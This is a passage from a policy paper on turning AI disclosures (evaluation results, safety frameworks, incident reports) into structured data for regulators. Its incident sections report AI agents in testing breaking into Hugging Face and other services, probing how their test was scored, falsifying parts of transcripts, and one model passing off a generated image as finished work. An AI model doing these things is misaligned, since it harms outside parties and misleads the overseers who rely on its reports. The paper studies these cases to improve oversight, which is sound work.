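Setting names are also hard to compare. "High" at one company may involve far more reasoning than "high" at another, and a company can change what "high" means in the next version. A record should give both the name of the setting and the average number of tokens or dollars per task.

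Even developers can get these settings wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one test from "max effort" to "high effort". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several charts. Anthropic listed the changes at the front of the document, but someone who had already copied the old values would have to check the document again to see them. If each result were a record with an identifier, software could find every copy of an incorrect one.

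### Existing formats for test results

A regulator could base the record on Every Eval Ever, the format behind the database described above. It already has fields for the source of a result, the model, the settings and the score, and an optional file for the model's answers to individual questions. It can automatically convert the output of three widely used testing programs, so a developer that uses one of them would have little to enter by hand.

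The format also records whether a higher score is better or worse. A score of 0.31 would be poor on most programming tests, but might be good on a test of how often a model produces abusive text. The format also records which program calculated the score, because different programs can give the same model different scores. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the testing software differed.

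Even the same measurement can produce different numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues calculated a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from identical predictions. Both values would pass a format check in a field called "perplexity".

Accepted records in the database can't be changed. Anyone who finds an error has to publish a correction or retraction. Both LLaMA scores stay in the database, with their different settings. In AI regulation, the same rule would prevent a developer from quietly replacing an embarrassing result.

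Evaluation Cards, a project by Reuel and colleagues, adds more precise names for tests. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced part of a 500-question version published by one organisation. The project also flags conflicting scores. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, 94 had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

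Both formats would need changes before a regulator could rely on them. Reuel and colleagues check, at a minimum, for temperature and maximum output length, and for agents also the software, plan and limits. This minimum leaves out the effort setting, which can matter more than temperature for models that reason at length. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly covers tests judged by people, such as the RLI.

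About two lines of text can fill more than half of the record's fields. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1% on the company's test of office work, at maximum effort and with one attempt per task. It also gives the type of agent software and the date.

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 , covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions, and it includes a three-page template. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. According to a comparison by Reuel and colleagues, STREAM partly covers what to report but does not provide a data format. A regulator could take the questions from STREAM and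 store the short answers in a format like Every Eval Ever.

### What should stay in prose

Some of STREAM's questions have no short answer, such as why a developer decided that a model was safe to release after a worrying test result. A data field can also misrepresent a judgement. METR's report on Mythos 5.2, for example, considered the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on one task, in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. A field with the value "substantially better" would make this judgement look like a measurement.

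The limits of a test also need explaining. The RLI excludes projects that require talking to clients, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that Fable 5.2 could do. A pass or fail grade can also leave out details that a client, or anyone studying deception, would want to know. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

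Prose and data work better together if the prose cites the records. A developer who writes that a model adds little risk in biology could list the identifiers of the test results behind that judgement. Readers could then see which results the developer relied on and which it left out.

### Not tested, not disclosed, not applicable and zero

Anthropic's table has a dash where Gemini 4 Carbon's RLI score would be. Perhaps nobody ran the test, or perhaps someone did but hadn't published the result by the time Anthropic made the table. Company accounts have the same problem, because a dash in a column of figures can mean zero or no value. XBRL lets the filer tag it as either 0 or "nil", which means that the fact has no value. AI disclosures need more codes than that:

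| Code | Meaning | What software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The model took the test and got nothing right | Include it in averages |
| Not tested | Nobody ran the test | Leave it out of averages and count it as a gap |
| Not disclosed | The developer has a result but is withholding it | Leave it out of averages, count it as a gap and show the reason |
| Not applicable | The test doesn't suit the model, such as an image test for a model that reads only text | Leave it out and don't count it as a gap |

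Settings also need a "not recorded" option for when a developer no longer knows a value, such as how many tokens a model used. Batzner and colleagues sensibly have their format mark unknown settings as absent and never fill in a default value.

Fable 5's first RLI score shows how much the codes can matter. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had reached 16.1%. But the testers had completed only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the work, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Fable 5 had passed about 35 of them. Dividing by 218 gives 16.1%, while counting the 22 untested projects as failures gives 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's page now gives 15.8%, which three more passes among those 22 projects would produce. Each number is correct for what it measures, but readers can tell why they differ only if the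 record includes the number of untested projects.

Even a score of zero can be misleading. Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests of an open model called Pythia and found that, on one of them, the model's answers in the official results were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun the model produced answers, and its scores were low but above zero. The original zeros came from a technical fault and should have counted as "not tested". Software can catch this error if the record includes the number of blank answers.

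Developers would have an incentive to choose the most flattering code. "Not applicable" looks better than "not tested", which looks better than using "not disclosed" to withhold a bad result. Software can limit this by checking other fields. For example, it can reject "not applicable" for an image test if the model's record lists images among its inputs. For "not disclosed", the form can ask for a reason, as California already does for redactions, to the extent that security and trade secrets allow. "Not tested" is the hardest to check, because only the developer knows what it ran. Requiring a date on every result helps a little. If a developer enters "not tested" in March and in June publishes a result dated February, the two records contradict each other.

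## Turning safety frameworks into commitments that can be tracked

A safety framework is the hardest of the three documents to turn into data. A test result is a number with conditions attached, but a framework consists mostly of the developer's promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. The condition, the precaution and the exceptions may be on different pages, and few of them involve numbers.

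### How the SEC tags prose

Financial reports also contain long explanations, and filers tag these in layers. A filer first puts one tag, called a text block, around a whole note to the accounts. The SEC's staff call this Level 1 in *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure*. The filer then tags the tables and individual amounts inside the note.

In *Improving Disclosure with Smart Data*, Fleming (2016), then the SEC's Investor Advocate, asked the SEC to do the same for the rest of the annual report, which had no tags at the time. Fleming argued that a text block helps a search engine find a company's accounting policy even if the passage lacks the analyst's keywords. Language models can now often find such passages without tags, so AI frameworks would gain more from the detailed tags than from the blocks around them.

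The SEC has since extended tagging to one mostly narrative subject. Each year, companies must describe how they manage and oversee cybersecurity risk, and the SEC's filing system has supported tags for these descriptions since 16 September 2024 (SEC, 2024). The SEC's guide for filers lists ten text blocks and six yes-or-no flags (SEC, 2026). Where the rule requires companies to disclose "whether and how" they do something, the flag records whether they do it and the text block records how. Three of the flags have no text block of their own. One of these records whether the company uses outside assessors or consultants, and it has no text block because the rule doesn't require companies to say how.

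According to the guide, text blocks can be hard to apply when one paragraph answers several questions, or when a company begins an answer in one section and finishes it in another. Numbers are also a problem, because filers must tag each one separately but the taxonomy has no standard concepts for them. XBRL US (2024) expected that filers would need custom tags for many of these figures, such as the number of days a company takes to contain an incident, which would make them hard to compare. AI frameworks contain few numbers, but some matter a lot, such as the number of days a developer has to publish a risk analysis. An AI vocabulary should include standard terms for these from the start.

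### What a yes-or-no field adds

A yes/no flag lets an analyst count the companies that use outside assessors, or list those that stopped using them last year, without reading thousands of reports. But a company that hired a consultant for one afternoon and a company with a permanent outside team both answer "yes". Once every competitor answers "yes", a company has little reason to add detail that someone could later hold against it, and the text beside the flag may become boilerplate.

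A flag can also contradict the sentence it marks. In one of the SEC guide's examples, a sentence names a deputy officer as responsible for cybersecurity, but the flag for whether any managers are responsible is set to "false". The error seems to come from confusing this flag with the one that records whether those managers report to the board. A company that made the same mistake would file a valid but unfaithful tag.

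AI disclosure proposals contain similar questions. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit coalition, suggests that companies report whether they have a board-approved public commitment to responsible AI principles. Almost any large company could say yes. The draft also suggests that they report who owns each risk and what thresholds trigger the board's attention. These make better fields because a company has to answer with a name or a condition.

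### A record for one commitment

The table shows a possible record for one commitment in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The commitment concerns AI that could automate research, which might speed up the development of weapons and of AI itself.

| Field | Entry | What the policy leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk area | Automated research; for now, Anthropic tests only for AI research | Nothing |
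| Threshold | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause | How to measure AI progress |
| Evidence that a model has reached it | **Undefined** | Which tests count, and what results |
| Required safeguard | Security research projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review | How secure the models must be |
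| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors | Nothing |
| Deadline | 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than those already analysed | When the safeguards must be ready |
| Exceptions | Anthropic doesn't guarantee a level of safety for AI this advanced, and its safety goals can change | What would justify a change |
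| Version | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Nothing |
| Current status | **Undefined**; Anthropic discusses it in separate risk reports | Whether a model has reached the threshold |

The threshold is less precise than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't name a measure of what models can do. Anthropic defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would normally take two. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled if that increase happens in one year. But these figures measure what goes into a model, while the threshold concerns what models can do. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

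The evidence field is empty because Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap, since it bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI does set test scores in advance, but it treats a high score as a warning rather than proof that the model has a dangerous capability. A low score can help rule the capability out. The record should therefore have separate entries for evidence that rules out crossing a threshold and evidence that confirms it.

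The safeguard field needs to specify how strong the protection must be. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI's 2025 policy for listing safeguards without generally specifying how much assurance they had to provide, and concluded that the policy therefore wasn't much of a commitment.

Some commitments also need a link to another record. The record above, for example, leaves out Anthropic's promise, in an appendix, to delay development as needed if it reaches the same threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

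The status field needs a third option, "cannot rule out", alongside "reached" and "not reached". Anthropic (2026) judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The third option would cover both cases. Each status also needs a date.

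Finally, the record should name the document that contains the commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish one framework to meet their legal duties and another that describes their own approach. OpenAI (2026) says its second framework also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires, so a regulator needs to know which of the two contains a given commitment.

### Finding a weakened promise

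Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and, for several of them, provides a copy with every edit marked. It lists no marked copy for version 3.0, the biggest revision, published in February 2026. In the changelog, Anthropic describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary. A marked copy might not have helped much, because it would highlight nearly every sentence.

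Comparing records would be more useful. This table draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

| Field | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Next threshold for AI research | A model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one |
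| Promise at that threshold | A case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards published safety goals; Anthropic now only recommends a "strong argument" for safety to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Pause | No general promise to pause |

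If each commitment had a permanent identifier, software could flag that the lower threshold had disappeared and that a security commitment had become a recommendation. To detect the second change, the record would also need a field stating whether each promise is unconditional, dependent on competitors, a goal, or a recommendation to others. The comparison would also show that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

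The exceptions field might have prevented some of the argument that followed by showing the exception next to the promise from the beginning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But according to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. They thought a pause had always been unlikely and, after initial dismay, came to prefer the more candid new version.

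A small edit can weaken a commitment too. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. It explained the change in its changelog, but readers would need the old wording to judge how much it mattered. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its framework allowed six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing. A tracker would show a missed deadline followed by a longer one, and readers could decide whether the explanation was convincing.

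Comparing web pages automatically isn't a good substitute. In July 2026 the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, but the only change was a reference to a different OpenAI article. The service correctly rated the change as low severity, but someone had to read the alert to learn that no commitment had changed.

Software should also compare all of a developer's frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead (Fortune, 2025). Manipulation appears again in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, but without the defined tiers that the document has for other risks. A tracker that followed only the Preparedness Framework would show manipulation as deleted, while one that followed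 both would show it as a risk with an empty threshold field.

### What happens when people grade frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked 12 companies' frameworks for nine elements. All 12 had some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored frameworks from the same 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. The median score for governance was 20%, although METR had found accountability in every framework. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. A field that recorded only whether a framework covers accountability would not have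 shown these gaps.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are unsurprising in a young field. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could be much more specific than they are.

Small differences between the scores mean little. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four areas and another for governance. Two more reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The paper doesn't report how often the graders agreed before that. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, used a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the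 study, also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

Readers can check the grades because Stelling and colleagues published the relevant quotes and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, more than 100,000 words in total. If developers supplied commitment records, graders wouldn't have to search for each promise and could spend more time judging its quality. The study didn't judge quality, so a company could score well for having a threshold that was far too high. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) had proposed asking whether a framework would be effective, whether the company would follow it and whether outsiders could verify that, but it didn't grade any companies.

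### Would fixed fields make promises vaguer?

A developer that has to enter a threshold may choose one so vague that no model clearly meets it, because a precise threshold can force it to take expensive measures. Anthropic's experience supports this worry. According to Williams and Freund, it rewrote its policy partly because the old version had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. That doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but it shows that a precise threshold can become awkward for a developer.

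Neither company was filling in a form, however, so developers already have other reasons to be vague. A form makes vagueness easier to see. In prose, a promise to keep risk "acceptable" sounds like a standard. Anthropic's policy runs to 21 pages and is more detailed than most, yet the record above has two empty fields and four incomplete ones. Anthropic could reasonably answer that nobody knows how to fill some of them yet, and that specifying safeguards for future models is too rigid. The form should therefore accept "not yet defined" if the developer gives a reason and a date for reconsidering it.

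Box-ticking is harder to prevent. G42's framework provides for outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", and that kind of phrase would fill a field without committing the company to anything. Software can't reliably reject such answers, but the form can require developers to label each promise as something they will do, aim to do or may do, so that anyone can check the label against the text.

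Developers could also avoid empty fields by making fewer promises. To prevent this, a regulator could require a record for each topic the law requires a framework to cover, with "no commitment" as a permitted answer. It should avoid publishing the share of fields completed as a score, because developers could raise it with phrases like G42's.

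## Designing incident reports that can be counted and linked

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so details such as the dates, the companies involved and the damage fit into fields more easily than a promise about future models. Counting the reports is harder, because the total depends on which events qualify, who has to report them, when the deadline starts, and whether several reports of one event count as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine cases from safety-critical industries, discusses other design choices, such as whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives.

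### Which events qualify

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

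In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explained in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the law might not apply. Without injuries or mass damage, the break-in could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developer. They thought the deception was debatable, partly because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their finding strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk was materially higher, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to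 meet.

An event can move in or out of the official count as evidence arrives. A developer also has to assess the risk before it knows whether to report, even though officials want the report partly to assess the risk themselves. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so adding their counts would still leave out the same kinds of events.

A rule would be easier to apply if it were triggered by an observable event, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest requiring reports of safety and security failures before they cause harm. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a good reason not to demand long reports, but a short form takes a developer little effort, and officials could ask for more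 detail about the few events that need it.

### How the main schemes compare

| Scheme | What qualifies | First report due | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Four items |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Draft template in five sections |
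| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | A separate template |
| OECD framework | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory |

California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires four items, but not the model's name, the parties affected or any earlier report of the same event. The state would need these to count incidents by model or to spot duplicates, and could add them to its online form.

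The EU has two incident-reporting schemes. Under one, providers of high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices, report to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission published draft guidance and a form for these reports in September 2025 (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)), when it expected the duty to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties.

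Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which has its own template for these reports (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the July amendments, the AI Office will also receive reports about some high-risk systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. A single failure could lead to two reports to the same office on different forms, so each form should have a field for the other report's reference number.

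In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* as a benchmark that governments can adapt. The OECD says countries can share a reporting approach and still respond to incidents in their own ways. It started with 88 criteria from four sources and cut them to 29. Only seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. If reporters treat the other 22 like the optional settings in databases of AI test results, they will leave many empty. A regulator that wants to count incidents by model version, for example, should make that field mandatory.

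### When the deadline starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but a company can discover an incident in stages. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the timeline begins on 12 May, when agents in training first tried to communicate without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' later activity, and the next day the company connected that activity to the breach at Hugging Face.

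If the break-in had been reportable and the reporting period had started with the alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on 3 August. If the May activity had counted as a separate incident, its report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

A report should give separate dates, rather than one "incident date", for when the activity began and ended, when anyone at the company first noticed it, when the company understood what it was, and when the company told the people affected. The gap between first noticing the activity and understanding it shows how long warning signs went unrecognised.

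### What public databases count

Until official reports accumulate, most counts of AI incidents come from public collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, one of the OECD's four sources. Its editors work mostly from news stories and group articles about the same event under one incident number. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to collect and group news articles. The editors and the software can group the same articles differently, so the two collections can produce different totals from the same news.

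A collection built from news also misses incidents that journalists don't hear about. Mission Local mentions an incident in May, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, that became public only when Reuters reported it after the July break-in. A database built from news would not have included the incident until then, and a researcher who had downloaded it in July would still have the lower count.

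What counts as one incident can change the total more than missing events do. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events during the break-in, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, and about 700 agents took part, yet most databases would list one incident. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Readers can't compare that figure with a database's total unless they know what the state counted as one incident.

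People also classify the same event differently, as the dispute over California's threshold shows. A regulator can measure the problem by having two people classify the same reports independently, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 of 100 incidents as serious, and only three of those are the same. They still agree on 86 of the 100, because both call most incidents minor. If they had assigned their ten labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

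(0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.22, a change in the number of "serious" incidents could simply reflect a change of staff.

### Two precedents from financial regulation

Since December 2023 the SEC has required public companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Companies tag the attack's nature, scope, timing and effects. Another tag marks information they don't yet have, which they file in an amendment once they get it. The first filing stays in the SEC's public database, so anyone can see what the company knew at the time.

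AI regulators could copy the tag for missing information, which lets a company report on time without guessing. The deadline is a weaker model because it runs from when the company decides that the attack is material. A company that takes a month to decide can still file on time, although the SEC forbids unreasonable delay in making that decision.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must report major technology failures and cyberattacks on standard templates, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes. Companies must send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

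All three reports use one template, with more information required at each stage, and a reference code links them. A company can also report that an incident turned out not to be major. The incident then stays on record as reclassified, so officials can see how often initial classifications were wrong.

California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require it. Without amendments, the state's counts will reflect what developers knew in the first two weeks. DORA's staged reports would suit AI incidents better, but its four-hour deadline probably wouldn't work, because a bank can recognise a failed payment system faster than a developer can work out what hundreds of agents were doing.

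### One record for the Hugging Face break-in

The public account of the July break-in changed several times in six weeks, which shows what an incident record would need. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised that both companies were dealing with the same event only on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about its own investigation.

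If each company had filed a report before then, a regulator would have counted two incidents, one without a named developer. On 20 July the count should have dropped to one. The regulator should keep both reports and link them to a single event record, because Hugging Face's report would have the earlier date and the victim's own account of the damage.

The table shows how that record would have changed. It draws on The Record's summary of Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026), and the two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI's first statement includes updates added later.

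| Field | By 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the attack | Unknown | Unknown | About 700 |
| Main model | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model | The second model was a research prototype never meant for release | The research prototype was mainly responsible |
| Outside parties affected | Hugging Face | Also accounts on four other services | Also an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
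| Effects on Hugging Face | Access to some internal datasets and several credentials | No change | Dozens of servers affected, limited private data taken, and some private test data made public |
| Earliest related activity | Unknown | Unknown | 12 May |

Each entry needs its own source, date and period. For example, the figure of 700 agents comes from Wijk and colleagues, whose main count covers 8 to 13 July and who warn that their data missed a small part of the activity. If OpenAI later published a higher number for May to July, the regulator should add it beside the 700, because the two would cover different periods. If Wijk and colleagues revised their own number for the same days, the regulator should use the new number and keep the old one in the record, marked "superseded".

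Each outside party needs an identifier, even a confidential one, so that it isn't counted twice. The total was one on 21 July and five on 28 July. By 26 August it was either five or six, because OpenAI's July update didn't name the four services and the application at Modal might have been one of them.

Some fields in an incident report, such as the cause, should accept more than one answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI called the search for solutions online a primary driver, but it also described agents reasoning about the scoring. If the form accepted only one cause, an official would have to choose between these two explanations.

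The regulator also has to decide how many events there were. It could count one, since all the activity since May is connected. It could count two, because OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July and the agents had to start again. Or it could count three, treating the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Each count is defensible, so the regulator should publish its rule and link related events so that anyone who prefers another rule can recount.

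OpenAI already does part of this by putting dated updates above the original text of its first statement. As with corrected test scores, a permanent identifier would let software find copies of the old version. The event's number could also link California's lawsuit to the event, so that nobody counts the lawsuit as a new incident.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people notice and report. Suppose developers report 20% of 100 incidents in 2027 and 50% of 80 incidents in 2028. Reports would double from 20 to 40, even though incidents fell by a fifth.

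Something similar seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's review also found a few accounts that its models had accessed during other evaluations. At least some of these incidents happened before the companies began looking for them.

A regulator needs a measure of detection that doesn't depend on what developers choose to report, so that it can tell whether a rise in reported incidents reflects better reporting or worse behaviour. Each developer could search a random sample of its agents' activity every year, using the same method. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Such logs would also make the yearly search possible.

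A rate also needs a denominator that reflects how much the AI was used. If one developer reports ten incidents in 2 million agent runs and another reports four in 200,000, the first has the lower rate, 5 per million runs against 20. Runs vary in length, so hours of activity may be a better measure for agents that work for days. Internal tests and public use need separate rates, because developers often run internal tests with fewer safeguards.

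Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face break-in. About 6% of them used the message board if there were 20,000, or about 1.3% if there were 90,000. Even an exact percentage would be a poor measure of how often such a break-in happens, because the agents influenced one another. Counting 700 independent failures would be as misleading as counting every client's error separately when one financial printer had caused them all.

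Finally, the regulator needs to know which developers had nothing to report. According to Cal OES, large developers in California already send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, usually every three months. Adding the line "no reportable incidents in this period" to those summaries would let the regulator tell a developer with no incidents from one that had stopped reporting.

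### What to publish and what to keep confidential

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but companies can have trade secrets removed first (CalMatters, 2025). The public will get a yearly summary with anonymised totals, and the first is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

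Those totals cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could fall just because staff had less time. Anonymity will also be hard to preserve. If the summary lists one model theft in a year when one made the news, readers will know whose model it was. Statistical agencies often hide categories with very few cases, but there are so few AI developers that doing this could hide nearly everything.

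A developer may report a near miss more readily if the report is kept confidential from competitors, customers and lawyers. The Commission's template for general-purpose models includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Publishing details of an unfixed security flaw could also help other attackers, and a company that suffered a break-in may not want to be named publicly.

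But Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of competing companies, helped identify what was still unknown about the break-in. If OpenAI had reported only to the state, few of these experts would have had anything to examine. California's law requires a "short and plain statement", whereas OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages and the METR and Redwood analysis to 91 (Fortune, 2026).

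To protect sensitive details without hiding the whole report, a regulator could publish the event number, dates, type of incident, number of parties affected and current status soon after each report, and keep technical details and victims' names in a restricted section. Fields withheld because of a security flaw should have a review date, so that they become public once the flaw is fixed unless the developer gives a new reason to withhold them. For near misses, the regulator could leave the developer's name out of the public record but keep it on file, so that repeated incidents at the same company can still be linked.

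## Checking submissions automatically when they are filed

Once AI disclosures are filed as data, software can check them before a regulator accepts them. The SEC's filing system, EDGAR, checks every company filing this way. US bank regulators have banks run the checks themselves before filing. The two systems have had quite different results, partly because companies can ignore many of EDGAR's messages, while banks can't ignore theirs.

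### Five layers of checks

| Layer | Example from financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Format | Every amount has a unit |
| Required fields | The filing gives the company's fiscal year end |
| Arithmetic | Assets equal liabilities plus equity |
| Plausibility | Two figures for a company's shares don't differ by a factor of more than 100 |
| Earlier filings | A bank's assets haven't doubled in a year without an explanation |

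The order of the checks matters because later ones rely on earlier ones. In one rule described by XBRL US, software confirms that all the parts of an equation are present before testing whether they balance, because a missing figure would otherwise look like an arithmetic error. According to the SEC's *Understand Messages Reported by EDGAR*, if EDGAR doesn't recognise the type of filing, it can't determine which requirements apply, so it stops and warns that there may be other errors. A filer can therefore fix one mistake, resubmit and then learn of others.

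Comparing a filing with earlier ones can expose mistakes that look harmless in a single file, such as the leftover dates described in XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes* (2022). If a company tags its 2025 revenue with 2024 dates, the number may look normal, but last year's filing gave a different revenue for 2024, and software that has both files can flag the conflict.

### What EDGAR rejects and what it only warns about

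EDGAR suspends (does not accept) a filing for faults such as incorrect syntax in the main document, dates outside an acceptable range or a duplicate submission, according to the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2024).

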